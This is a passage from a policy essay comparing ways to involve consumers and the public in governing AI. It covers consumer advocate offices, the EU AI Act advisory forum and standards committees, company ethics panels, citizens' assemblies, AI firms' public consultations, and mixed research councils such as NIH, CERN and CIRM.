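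The study also found that the FDA was more likely to follow a committee whose members largely agreed. A consumer representative who votes against the other ten members could therefore have some influence by making the committee less united. But one dissenter in 11 reduces agreement only slightly, and the FDA can ignore the committee's advice altogether.

Outsiders who want to speak at these meetings also have little time to read the documents. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, told the FDA that the agency usually publishes them only two business days beforehand, although they can run to hundreds of pages. The group asked for five to seven days. A utility advocate has much longer to study a company's evidence and can also question the company's witnesses.

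### The EU's advisory forum

The European Union's AI Act gives civil society a formal role through an advisory forum. *Article 67* of the Act requires the forum's membership to be balanced among industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and universities, and between commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Commission appoints the members for two years.

The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Five other bodies have permanent places: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three organisations that write technical standards. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by a legal group that supports nonprofits and has a member on the forum, found that 36 of the 174, about a fifth, represent registered nonprofits. Academics can also count as non-commercial, so this doesn't show that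 the Commission broke the balance rule. But many nonprofits don't work on consumer issues, so consumer advocates probably hold fewer than a fifth of the places.

The forum has little power. It can prepare opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board, made up of representatives of national governments, asks. The Commission must also consult it before ordering technical standards or writing its own substitute for them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Article 67 gives members no right to see a company's test results, no say over penalties and no right of appeal if the Commission ignores them.

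The forum also started late. The Commission chose the members nine months after applications closed, and they first met on 19 June 2026. By then the Commission had done much of its work on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI without the forum's advice. In April, ECNL (2026) and more than 35 other organisations and researchers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, had urged the Commission to hurry. On 7 July the forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. Those rules will matter because a forum of 174 people will probably do most of its work in small groups, and industry has more staff to send to those groups.

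### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Technical standards could affect consumers more than the forum's opinions do. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, including those that sort job applicants. The standards turn these requirements into specific steps, and a company that follows a standard the Commission has approved can presume it is obeying the law. Someone drafting a standard on bias may therefore help decide how much a recruitment system can discriminate and still be presumed to comply with the Act.

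A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 committee members in January 2025, mainly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 (9%) from civil society.

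The European Commission disputes this picture. In its reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire of the committee's members, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The reply doesn't include civil society's own share or the number of respondents, and the results are on a platform that the public can't use.

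The two counts differ less than they appear to, because 45% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found did not work for corporations or consultancies either. Both counts may also be inaccurate. The Commission put the committee's size at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed many members, and it may have found a disproportionate number of consultants because they have more reason than civil servants to list their membership on LinkedIn. The questionnaire may have counted some self-employed consultants as independent. Neither count suggests that consumer groups have a large share, and the 9% from January 2025 is still the best available figure for civil society as a whole.

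The numbers also understate the companies' advantage. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. One committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries argue for the same position, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". People working for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. The official organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can join discussions but cannot vote.

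These organisations get public money. The EU gives the consumer organisation, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work across all kinds of product, and the trade union confederation €366,000. ANEC has experts in all the AI committee's working groups. The confederation has run a group on making the committee more inclusive since 2023, and the small business organisation leads the working group on risk management. So they have gained some influence without votes, through money and persistence, though how much will only be clear from the finished standards.

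Legal backing has already helped in one dispute. Large companies wanted to reuse an international standard that defined risk as risk to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that this would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements. Having an official who could reject the final text seems to have mattered more here than the balance of the committee.

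Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the process was secret and unbalanced. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' employers. The Commission objected that releasing unfinished work would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. It also argued that its usual rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose expertise it needed. On 25 November 2026, the ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. The Commission says it has no record of members' employers, so it could not publish that information itself. But the standards organisations could ask members to declare their employers without excluding anyone, so the worry about losing expertise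 doesn't justify secrecy.

### Panels that companies created

Companies often ask outsiders for advice, but usually for business reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with a survey of 130 people who develop AI and ten interviews. The guidance recommended involving outsiders in order to share power and anticipate harm. The developers mostly involved them to please customers or comply with rules. The researchers recruited most of the developers through a paid survey site, so the results may not describe the leading laboratories. However, the histories of four company panels are broadly consistent with the results.

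Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, having chosen the eight members itself. They included academics, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, but no consumer advocates. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and one of the academics withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

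The clearest case of a company panel changing a decision comes from Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 Axon set up an AI ethics board and chose its members, who included academics, civil rights advocates and people with police experience. The board saw plans for unreleased products. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was unreliable, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature.

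In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools despite the vote. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid a public outcry. The public resignations probably had more effect than the vote, but members could resign only once. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

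OpenAI also chose the members of its 2025 commission on charitable giving. The commission heard from nonprofits and community groups, but it had no reason to see unreleased models for its work on giving. In response to the commission's July report, OpenAI set up a $50 million fund for such groups. The commission thus influenced some of OpenAI's giving, while the attorneys general negotiated over who would control the company.

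In October 2025 OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. It chose researchers and clinicians who study mental health, child development and technology, along with Robert Ross, a paediatrician who had served on the commission. OpenAI had already consulted several of them on its parental controls, and it credited them with shaping the controls and the wording of alerts to parents about a teenager in distress. But OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, and it did not promise in the announcement to give members access to internal research or to publish their advice.

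Before joining such a panel, a consumer organisation should therefore ask for written guarantees, such as early access to plans, a published reply to its advice and freedom to speak publicly. Without them it may find, like Access Now at the Partnership on AI, that its strongest option is to resign.

### Captured or unrepresentative?

Companies might capture advocates by offering access, grants or the prospect of a job, or a governor might appoint someone who will not trouble a large employer. Fremeth and colleagues found that utility advocates reduced profits, and that the effect was larger for utilities with a bigger share of the state's electricity sales. A utility that supplied a whole state had an allowed return about 0.59 percentage points lower if the state had an advocate. This is good evidence against widespread capture, because captured advocates would make no difference to profits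 and large companies have the most to spend on capturing them. It doesn't rule out milder forms, because nobody knows how much a completely independent advocate would have achieved.

Worry about capture was also one reason states created these offices. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied why legislatures set them up at a time when many people suspected that utilities had too much influence over the commissions. An advocate with the right to appeal makes it harder for a commission to favour a utility quietly, and the utility would have to win over both to get an easy decision.

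Companies may respond by looking for allies. Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016), in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, argue that companies invest more in building support when they face more opposition in regulatory hearings. AI companies have plenty of money for this, and some community groups already take grants from the OpenAI Foundation. An official consumer advocate should not depend on such grants, even though taking one doesn't prove that a group has changed its views.

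Some evidence suggests that advocates don't represent all consumers equally. Most utility advocates must represent every type of customer, yet household bills seem to fall partly because businesses pay more. Fremeth and colleagues expected this because elected politicians appoint many of the advocates and households have more votes than businesses. An AI advocate might likewise favour chatbot users over people who live near data centres.

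Open hearings would not solve this problem. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* describes a study of 1,481 public statements at FDA drug meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their families made 48% of the statements, while public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease made 13%. Most speakers supported approval. Patients have every right to be there, but people who might later suffer from a side effect don't yet know to come.

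It is probably best to let several groups take part. In rate cases, organisations for retired people and for industrial customers can apply to argue alongside the official advocate. A law on AI could likewise let privacy groups, trade unions and people who live near data centres argue against the consumer office where their interests conflict.

### An advocate's office for AI: an illustration

Prices have risen by about half since 2009, so the average utility advocate's office would cost roughly $1.5–3 million a year today. An office for AI research would cost more, because people who can test advanced models earn high salaries. The table is an invented example of a national office with 15 staff, as many as a larger-than-average utility office had in 2009. The salaries and other costs are assumptions.

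| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Five lawyers and policy specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads | $1.25 million |
| Six AI specialists at $500,000 each | $3 million |
| Four people for consumer complaints, research and administration at $175,000 each | $0.7 million |
| Computing power and outside experts | $1.5 million |
| Surveys of users and other people affected | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$6.95 million** |

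This is more than twice the cost of a typical utility office but tiny for the industry. Anthropic alone could pay it with about 0.02% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026. A levy on all the largest developers would be fairer. Setting the levy in law for several years would make it harder for a legislature to punish the office for one unpopular case.

Six specialists could not check every model or research project. New Hampshire's utility advocate spends most of its limited resources on cases that involve an important policy or precedent, or would be especially costly for customers. An AI office could do the same and take three or four cases a year, such as a model that gives teenagers dangerous advice or an experiment with agents that might escape onto the internet.

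A case could work like this:

1. A developer tells a regulator that it plans to release a model above a certain level of capability, or to run a type of experiment that the law lists as risky.
2. The advocate's office receives the developer's safety tests and incident reports, under a duty to protect trade secrets.
3. Its specialists repeat the most important tests, and its lawyers submit any objections by a fixed deadline.
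4. The regulator publishes its decision and answers each objection.
5. If the answer has no reasonable basis in the evidence, the office can appeal to a court, which decides whether the release or experiment must wait.

The office could not choose research projects, and it would probably struggle to put new subjects on the regulator's agenda. Utility advocates can ask a commission to open a rate review when they think profits are too high, but they rarely succeed because the evidence is hard to get. They may have more influence before a case begins. Utilities with an advocate in their state asked for fewer reviews, and Fremeth and colleagues think this is partly because those utilities controlled their costs more tightly. An AI company that expected a public challenge might likewise test a model more carefully, or it might release the model first in a country without an advocate.

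In the United States, utilities need a commission's permission to raise prices, but advanced AI models don't need a federal regulator's approval, so an advocate would have no decision to contest. Until that changes, an American advocate's office could complain to the Federal Trade Commission, bring evidence to state attorneys general and comment on new rules. Existing utility advocates can already help people who live near data centres more concretely by arguing in rate cases over who should pay for the new power lines.

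## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations

A citizens' assembly is a group of members of the public, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Unlike a consumer advocate's office, it can include people who never use a chatbot, and it can consider broad questions such as how much risk AI companies should be allowed to impose on everyone else. AI companies have used parts of this method since 2022, but mainly to ask how chatbots should behave.

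### How an assembly runs

The sponsor of a citizens' assembly, usually a government, sets the question and hires an independent organiser. The organiser invites a large random sample of households and draws the members from those who accept, using quotas so that the group resembles the population. Six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose organisers wrote to 30,000 households in 2019. About 1,700 people accepted, and a computer drew 110 of them to match the country on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home and concern about climate change. Organisers usually pay members, because otherwise people with little money or spare time would drop out.

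The choice of experts leaves the most room for bias. An assembly that heard only from AI companies' researchers would probably have different concerns from one that heard only from their critics. Organisers therefore often ask an advisory group whose members disagree with one another to choose the speakers. Some also let the assembly call its own witnesses.

Members typically meet over several weekends. They question the experts together, then talk in small groups, where a facilitator stops confident speakers from taking over. They draft recommendations and vote on them, usually by secret ballot. Some assemblies adopt a recommendation by simple majority, while others require 75% or 80%.

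The sponsor should say in advance what it will do with the result. Ireland's government promised to respond within four months to each report of its 2012–14 Convention on the Constitution. British Columbia went further in 2004 and promised a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly chose. Almost 58% of voters backed the assembly's choice, but the government had required 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

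Citizens' assemblies suit some AI decisions much better than others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who must act fast in an emergency, and could later review whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could not decide within hours whether to shut down a swarm of escaped agents, but it could specify beforehand when a company must do so. *AI governance*, a page by DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, suggests that their slowness may be an advantage because deliberation might slow decisions "just enough" to make them legitimate and safe.

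### Why volunteers differ from a lottery sample

An open consultation attracts people who already care about the subject. Suppose 1,000 people answer an online question about whether AI research should slow down. Suppose also that graduates make up 40% of adults but 70% of respondents, and that respondents are keener on AI than other people with the same education.

| | Share of adults | Share of volunteers | Weight | Adults who want a slowdown | Volunteers who want a slowdown |
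|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 40% | 30% |
| Non-graduates | 60% | 30% | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | | 52% | 36% unweighted, 42% weighted |

Weighting counts each non-graduate as two people and each graduate as a little over half a person, so that each group's share matches its share of the public. This raises the estimate from 36% to 42%, which closes only six of the 16 points between the volunteers and the public. The organiser can weight by age and region in the same way, but that can't remove the other ten points, which arose because AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer, whatever their education. Weighting also reduces precision, so these 1,000 answers give an estimate about as precise as 700 from a balanced group would.

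A lottery would come close to 52% if everyone it picked took part. Real assemblies do worse because most people decline, as about 94% of the households did in the British case. Organisers can't weight members' contributions to a discussion, so they balance the group with quotas. An assembly on AI would need a quota for attitudes, like Climate Assembly UK's for concern about the climate, because that removes some of the bias that quotas for age and education leave.

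### How often governments act on the results

*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, provides the broadest count. It covered nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies but had data on what governments did afterwards for only 55. Governments had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those 55 cases, and none in 11%. These figures probably overstate how often governments act on recommendations, because a government that ignored its assembly has little reason to keep track.

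Counts of adopted proposals also depend heavily on how far a proposal can be weakened and still be counted. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, with 150 members, made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, says the authorities implemented over 60% of them. In March 2021 the French news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10% intact. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of ten on average.

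Ireland has the best-known successes with citizens' assemblies. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and legal abortion in 2018, in both cases after an assembly had recommended the change. The 2012–14 convention that recommended same-sex marriage also recommended a referendum on votes at 16, but the government never held it. A third of that convention's members were politicians, which may have helped some of its ideas through parliament but also made it less independent.

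In 2024 Taiwan's government used the method to address scam advertisements with faked images of famous people. It sent 200,000 text messages asking what to do about the advertisements, then chose 447 volunteers by lottery to deliberate in 44 online rooms. The volunteers wanted platforms to pay for victims' losses, among other things, and parliament passed a law along those lines. The government already wanted to solve the problem, which probably made the advice easier to act on.

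Results are weaker when no single sponsor can carry out the recommendations. Drawing on the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that institutions will not implement citizens' proposals without outside pressure. It recommended working closely with decision-makers while also enlisting the media and social movements. Officials can also help draft the proposals, as they do with Paris's permanent citizens' assembly, a process Claudia Chwalisz examines in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In the same collection, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online consultations can attract many people and still have no influence unless an institution has committed to act.

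### What AI companies have asked the public

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI on its grant programme, reviews most of the companies' attempts in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small-group discussions online | Unclear |
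| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposing and voting on rules for a chatbot | A test model, then one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Grants of $100,000 to design ways of consulting the public | No direct change to ChatGPT |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each, by Landemore's count | Small-group discussions online | Unclear |
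| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | Just over 1,000 people in several countries | Ranking a chatbot's possible answers | Some edits to its rules for models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Conversations with an AI interviewer | Unclear |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment was the most direct test of whether public input changes a model. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited a roughly representative sample of American adults, who could suggest rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's version. The public version placed more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of disabled people.

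Anthropic then trained one small model on each document. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. That model was built for research. Customers got a much smaller change in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights, drawn from the experiment, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's 2025 survey had a more direct effect. Participants ranked several possible answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. The company set the questions and decided which disagreements mattered, so the survey was consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

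Meta's forums came closest to an assembly, because participants talked to each other. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run them, surveys people before and after they deliberate to see whether their views change. The 2023 and 2024 forums covered questions such as how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long it should keep their data. A company loses little by accepting the public's advice on such questions.

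None of these six exercises asked the public which research a company should do or how fast it should go. Anthropic's interviewer asked users what they hoped to use AI for, which could inform a research agenda, but users had no part in deciding what the company did with the answers. In another project in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. Their answers could have guided safety research, but did not address whether to build the systems that create the risks.

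The largest of these exercises did not lead to a larger public role. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with some outside experts and input from the model itself. The tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. She also thinks OpenAI's grant programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

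### Why participation reaches research so rarely

Staff inside AI companies often know how to involve the public but can't get the time or money for it, even when they promote participation internally. Groves and colleagues (2023) interviewed people at commercial AI laboratories for *Going Public* and found that they could describe good practice but had rarely seen it done. Kallina and colleagues stress that the interviewees already liked the idea, so enthusiasm elsewhere in the industry may be much lower.

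Habit matters as well as cost. Kallina and colleagues trace companies' current methods of involving outsiders to two older traditions in software, one focused on pleasing customers and the other on making products easy to use. Both include only people who buy or use the product, which leaves out people such as job applicants rejected by an AI system. University researchers don't share power much more readily. In a review of 80 research articles on software projects with outside participants, most projects gave those participants no influence over the core objectives.

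Participation also tends to come too late. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Delgado and colleagues that most efforts begin after developers have made the main design decisions. It draws on the example of 1970s Scandinavia, where trade unions and researchers worked together on how new machines would enter the workplace, but applies this tradition mostly to products built on top of large models. Training the models themselves can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues think no community-based process can realistically overcome that barrier.

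This argument is convincing if taking part means helping to build the model. Volunteers in Africa, many without formal training, have built smaller translation systems for more than 30 languages, but a billion-dollar project leaves no room for that kind of work. People don't need to build a model to decide whether a company should build it, just as British Columbia's assembly members did not need to run an election to choose a voting system. Cost is therefore a weaker explanation for why nobody asks the public about the goals than for why the public doesn't help with the engineering.

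### Voting rules for each stage of development

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want people to decide collectively at every stage of AI development, including whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, what data to train it on, how to design it and what goals it should learn to pursue. At each stage they would use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. The theory includes precise fairness criteria for voting rules, so outsiders could check whether a company's consultation method meets them.

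One of the problems they borrow is multi-winner voting, in which a group picks several options from a list. A standard criterion for it is justified representation. Suppose 100 people choose five training goals and may each approve as many as they like. Under this criterion, if at least 20 people (100 divided by five) all approve the same goal, at least one of them must have approved one of the five chosen goals.

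Now suppose 62 people approve the same five goals, all about speed and cost. Another 25 approve only privacy, and 13 approve only low energy use. If the five goals with the most approvals win, the 62 people's goals take all five places. That fails the test, because the 25 who want privacy get nothing even though they are a large enough group.

Proportional approval voting meets the criterion. Under this rule, a voter's first successful goal adds one point, the second adds half a point, the third adds a third of a point, and so on. The fifth speed-and-cost goal would add 62 ÷ 5 = 12.4 points, while privacy would add 25, so privacy takes its place. Energy use would add 13 points, less than the 15.5 from the fourth speed-and-cost goal, so it is not selected. The 13 people who wanted it are too few for the criterion to protect.

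A proportional rule like this would suit dividing a research budget, but it would be a bad way to decide on dangerous projects, because 20 people who wanted a model that could design viruses should not get one just because they are owed a proportional share. The result also depends on who writes the list of options and who votes. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle those questions democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but they leave the design of institutions to others. People could use their criteria to show that a company's consultation was unfair, but not to make the company hold one.

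### An assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, applies the idea to the hardest of these decisions, how fast companies should improve their most advanced models.

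The essay followed a call for a slower pace by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, which Sam Altman endorsed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that this rare agreement changes little by itself, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

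They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", after a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only if he stops trusting the others. Companies and countries therefore need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need coercion. Inspectors with access to the laboratories can provide some of that assurance by checking whether a company keeps to the pace it promised. But a rival has little reason to trust inspectors whom the company brought in and who judge it against its own limits, so companies and countries also need an observer that every side trusts.

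The assembly's members would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. In her August essay, Landemore chose the United Nations to convene a related global assembly, partly so that technology companies would not end up owning a process they had begun. The UN is an awkward sponsor for an assembly meant to be independent of governments, since governments run it.

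Under this argument, the companies would keep to a shared pace because they wanted to and could see others doing the same, not because they were legally bound. In the August essay, Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court enforces it. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily, but thinks a weak norm is better than none. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

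This can work only if the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 75%, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. A trusted witness could raise its confidence past that point. But if racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, the company does better by racing whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to slow down gives it no reason to do the same.

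The US government seemed to see it the second way when Trump threatened companies that slowed down. Competition law gave it a way to act on that threat. Austin writes that the companies had called this law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House accord seems to let them meet about safety standards, but she thinks the administration could still bring a case against a joint slowdown it disliked. Companies that followed an assembly's advice would therefore need a promise of immunity, which only a government could give.

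An assembly might still have some influence on companies through their staff. OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision in 2023, and many AI researchers already want a slowdown. If those researchers considered the assembly fair, a clear verdict from it could make them harder for executives to ignore.

Another objection is that a few hundred people can't represent eight billion, though random samples do represent large populations fairly well. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tend to reach the same conclusions. Small groups are riskier, because a people that makes up 1% of humanity, about 80 million, would have no member in 37% of assemblies of 100 drawn purely at random. Tang also accepted that a lottery leaves most people uninvited, and wanted further meetings, open to everyone, to inform the assembly.

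A global assembly would also take years to do well, and AI development may outpace it. In August, Landemore proposed a three-stage process in response. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could replace the earlier text.

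The fast stage gives AI companies a great deal of influence. Their users are not a fair sample of humanity, and their models would summarise what people said. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of people's values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She would have several companies' models work together, so that their disagreements were recorded, and would rely on the later stages to correct them. She responds to the concern about the unfair sample by arguing that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations improved those constitutions rather than discarding them. That took more than a century in some countries, which may be too slow if the aim is to act before AI becomes dangerous.

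The organisations that could run the slower stages are only starting to work on AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly then being set up, but the assembly's first subject was the climate. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies into international AI policy, was still designing them in September 2026.

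The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on temporary groups chosen by lottery, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. The OpenAI case supports this. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition was still there to challenge California's agreement months after OpenAI signed it, which an assembly that disbanded after its final vote could not have done.

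## Publicly funded research bodies with mixed governing councils

For decades, some publicly funded research bodies have used permanent councils to give outsiders a part in deciding which research to fund. None of the AI companies' consultations let the public make that decision.

A legislature that funds research can decide who sits on the body that distributes the money, and it can attach conditions that bind anyone who takes it. It doesn't need a seat on a university's or company's own board to do either. But this influence depends on researchers needing the money, and while most academic biologists do, the leading AI companies do not.

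### The public third at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, consists mainly of institutes for subjects such as cancer, ageing and mental health. The U.S. Code's *Advisory councils* requires the health secretary to appoint a council for each institute. Most councils have up to 18 appointed members. Two-thirds of these must be leading scientists and health specialists, and the rest must come from the general public and include leaders in fields such as law, public policy and economics.

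An institute needs recommendations from both its council and a panel of scientific reviewers for most research grants above $50,000. The council therefore effectively has a right of consent, which the President's science council lacks. But councils usually approve applications in large batches, so their public members probably have more influence in discussions of an institute's priorities than over any one grant.

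Officials from the NIH and from the defence and veterans' departments also attend, as non-voting members under a 1988 amendment recorded in the U.S. Code.

Reserving a third of the seats for the public gives it less influence than it seems to. The health secretary picks all 18 members and can fill a public seat with an economist or a hospital manager rather than someone from a patients' organisation. The 12 experts can also outvote the six public members. But a secretary who wanted a council made up only of scientists would need Congress to change the law, whereas a company can dissolve an advisory panel almost immediately.

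### Governments and physicists at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives governments much more control. Its council approves the research programme, adopts the budget and appoints the director-general. CERN's *Our Governance* explains that each member state has two delegates, one representing the government's administration and one representing national scientific interests. The two share a single vote, so a ministry and its physicists have to agree before voting. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although the council aims for near-unanimity.

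Pairing an official with a scientist seems to be a custom, since CERN's *Council rules of procedure* only require each state to appoint "one or two delegates".

Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it contributes. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as the smallest member. A large contributor can still use its money as leverage, because states choose which CERN programmes to join. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* requires each member to take part in at least one of the basic programmes.

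Consumers and the general public have no seats on CERN's governing council, which hardly matters for most particle physics but mattered somewhat in 2008, when some people feared that CERN's new collider would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. CERN asked a group of physicists to review the danger, its scientific policy committee endorsed their conclusion that the collider was safe, and the collider started up. The physicists were right, and a consumer representative could not have improved their calculations. But physicists and governments also decided for everyone how small a risk to the planet was acceptable. People who want outsiders to help govern AI research are mostly worried about decisions of that kind.

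### Patient advocates and California's stem cell money

In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of borrowing for stem cell research and created an agency to spend it, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). Its board had 29 members:

- 13 from universities and research institutes
- ten patient advocates, each with a link to a particular disease or group of diseases
- four from life science companies
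- a chair and a vice-chair

The patient advocates had about a third of the seats, like the public members at the NIH, but this board also made the final decisions on grants. It sometimes overruled its scientific reviewers. In September 2012 it awarded $20 million to StemCells Inc. for an Alzheimer's project that the reviewers had rejected, which shows that lay members who vote on grants can change where the money goes. The company closed in 2016 without an approved treatment. That one failure doesn't prove that the board was wrong to take risks, since patients with no good treatment may reasonably want to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed.

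The bigger problem was that the board gave money to its own members' employers. In December 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, published a review, *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine*. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem Cell Research Center Needs Overhaul, IOM Panel Says*, the reviewers praised CIRM for quickly awarding $1.3 billion to 59 institutions. But they found that "far too many" board members represented organisations that had won grants or benefited from them. They wanted most members to be independent, and oversight to be separate from day-to-day management.

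The reviewers objected to the seats for particular disease groups and to those for particular universities, but the two kinds of seat create different conflicts. An advocate for people with Parkinson's disease will probably favour research on Parkinson's, and everyone on the board knows it. A medical school dean who votes on grants to medical schools has a financial interest in the result. If the dean were excluded, CIRM could get the same expertise from its reviewers, but excluding the advocate would remove the perspective that the seat was meant to supply.

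CIRM responded by partly adopting that distinction. In January 2013 the board barred 13 members from voting on any award because they had ties to institutions that received its money. Three others with such ties could still vote, except on grants to their own institutions, according to California Stem Cell Report (2013), a blog that follows the agency. The 13 were probably the university and research institute members. If so, the patient advocates went from ten of 29 votes to ten of 16, and a conflict-of-interest rule would have given them a majority on grants without adding seats.

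That change fell well short of what the reviewers wanted, as one of their officials said in California Healthline's *IOM Official Says CIRM's Plan To Reduce Conflicts of Interest Falls Short*. The board's membership stayed the same, and the new rule covered only awards. CIRM had paid $700,000 for the review. In 2020 voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion and enlarged its board to 35 members.

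According to California Stem Cell Report, institutions linked to past or present board members had by about then received eight of every ten dollars of the $2.7 billion CIRM had awarded. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the board included people from most of California's leading research universities, which would have won a large share of the money anyway. But an agency that puts so many of its likely grantees on its board can't easily show that it treats other applicants fairly.

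### Who set the rules for recombinant DNA

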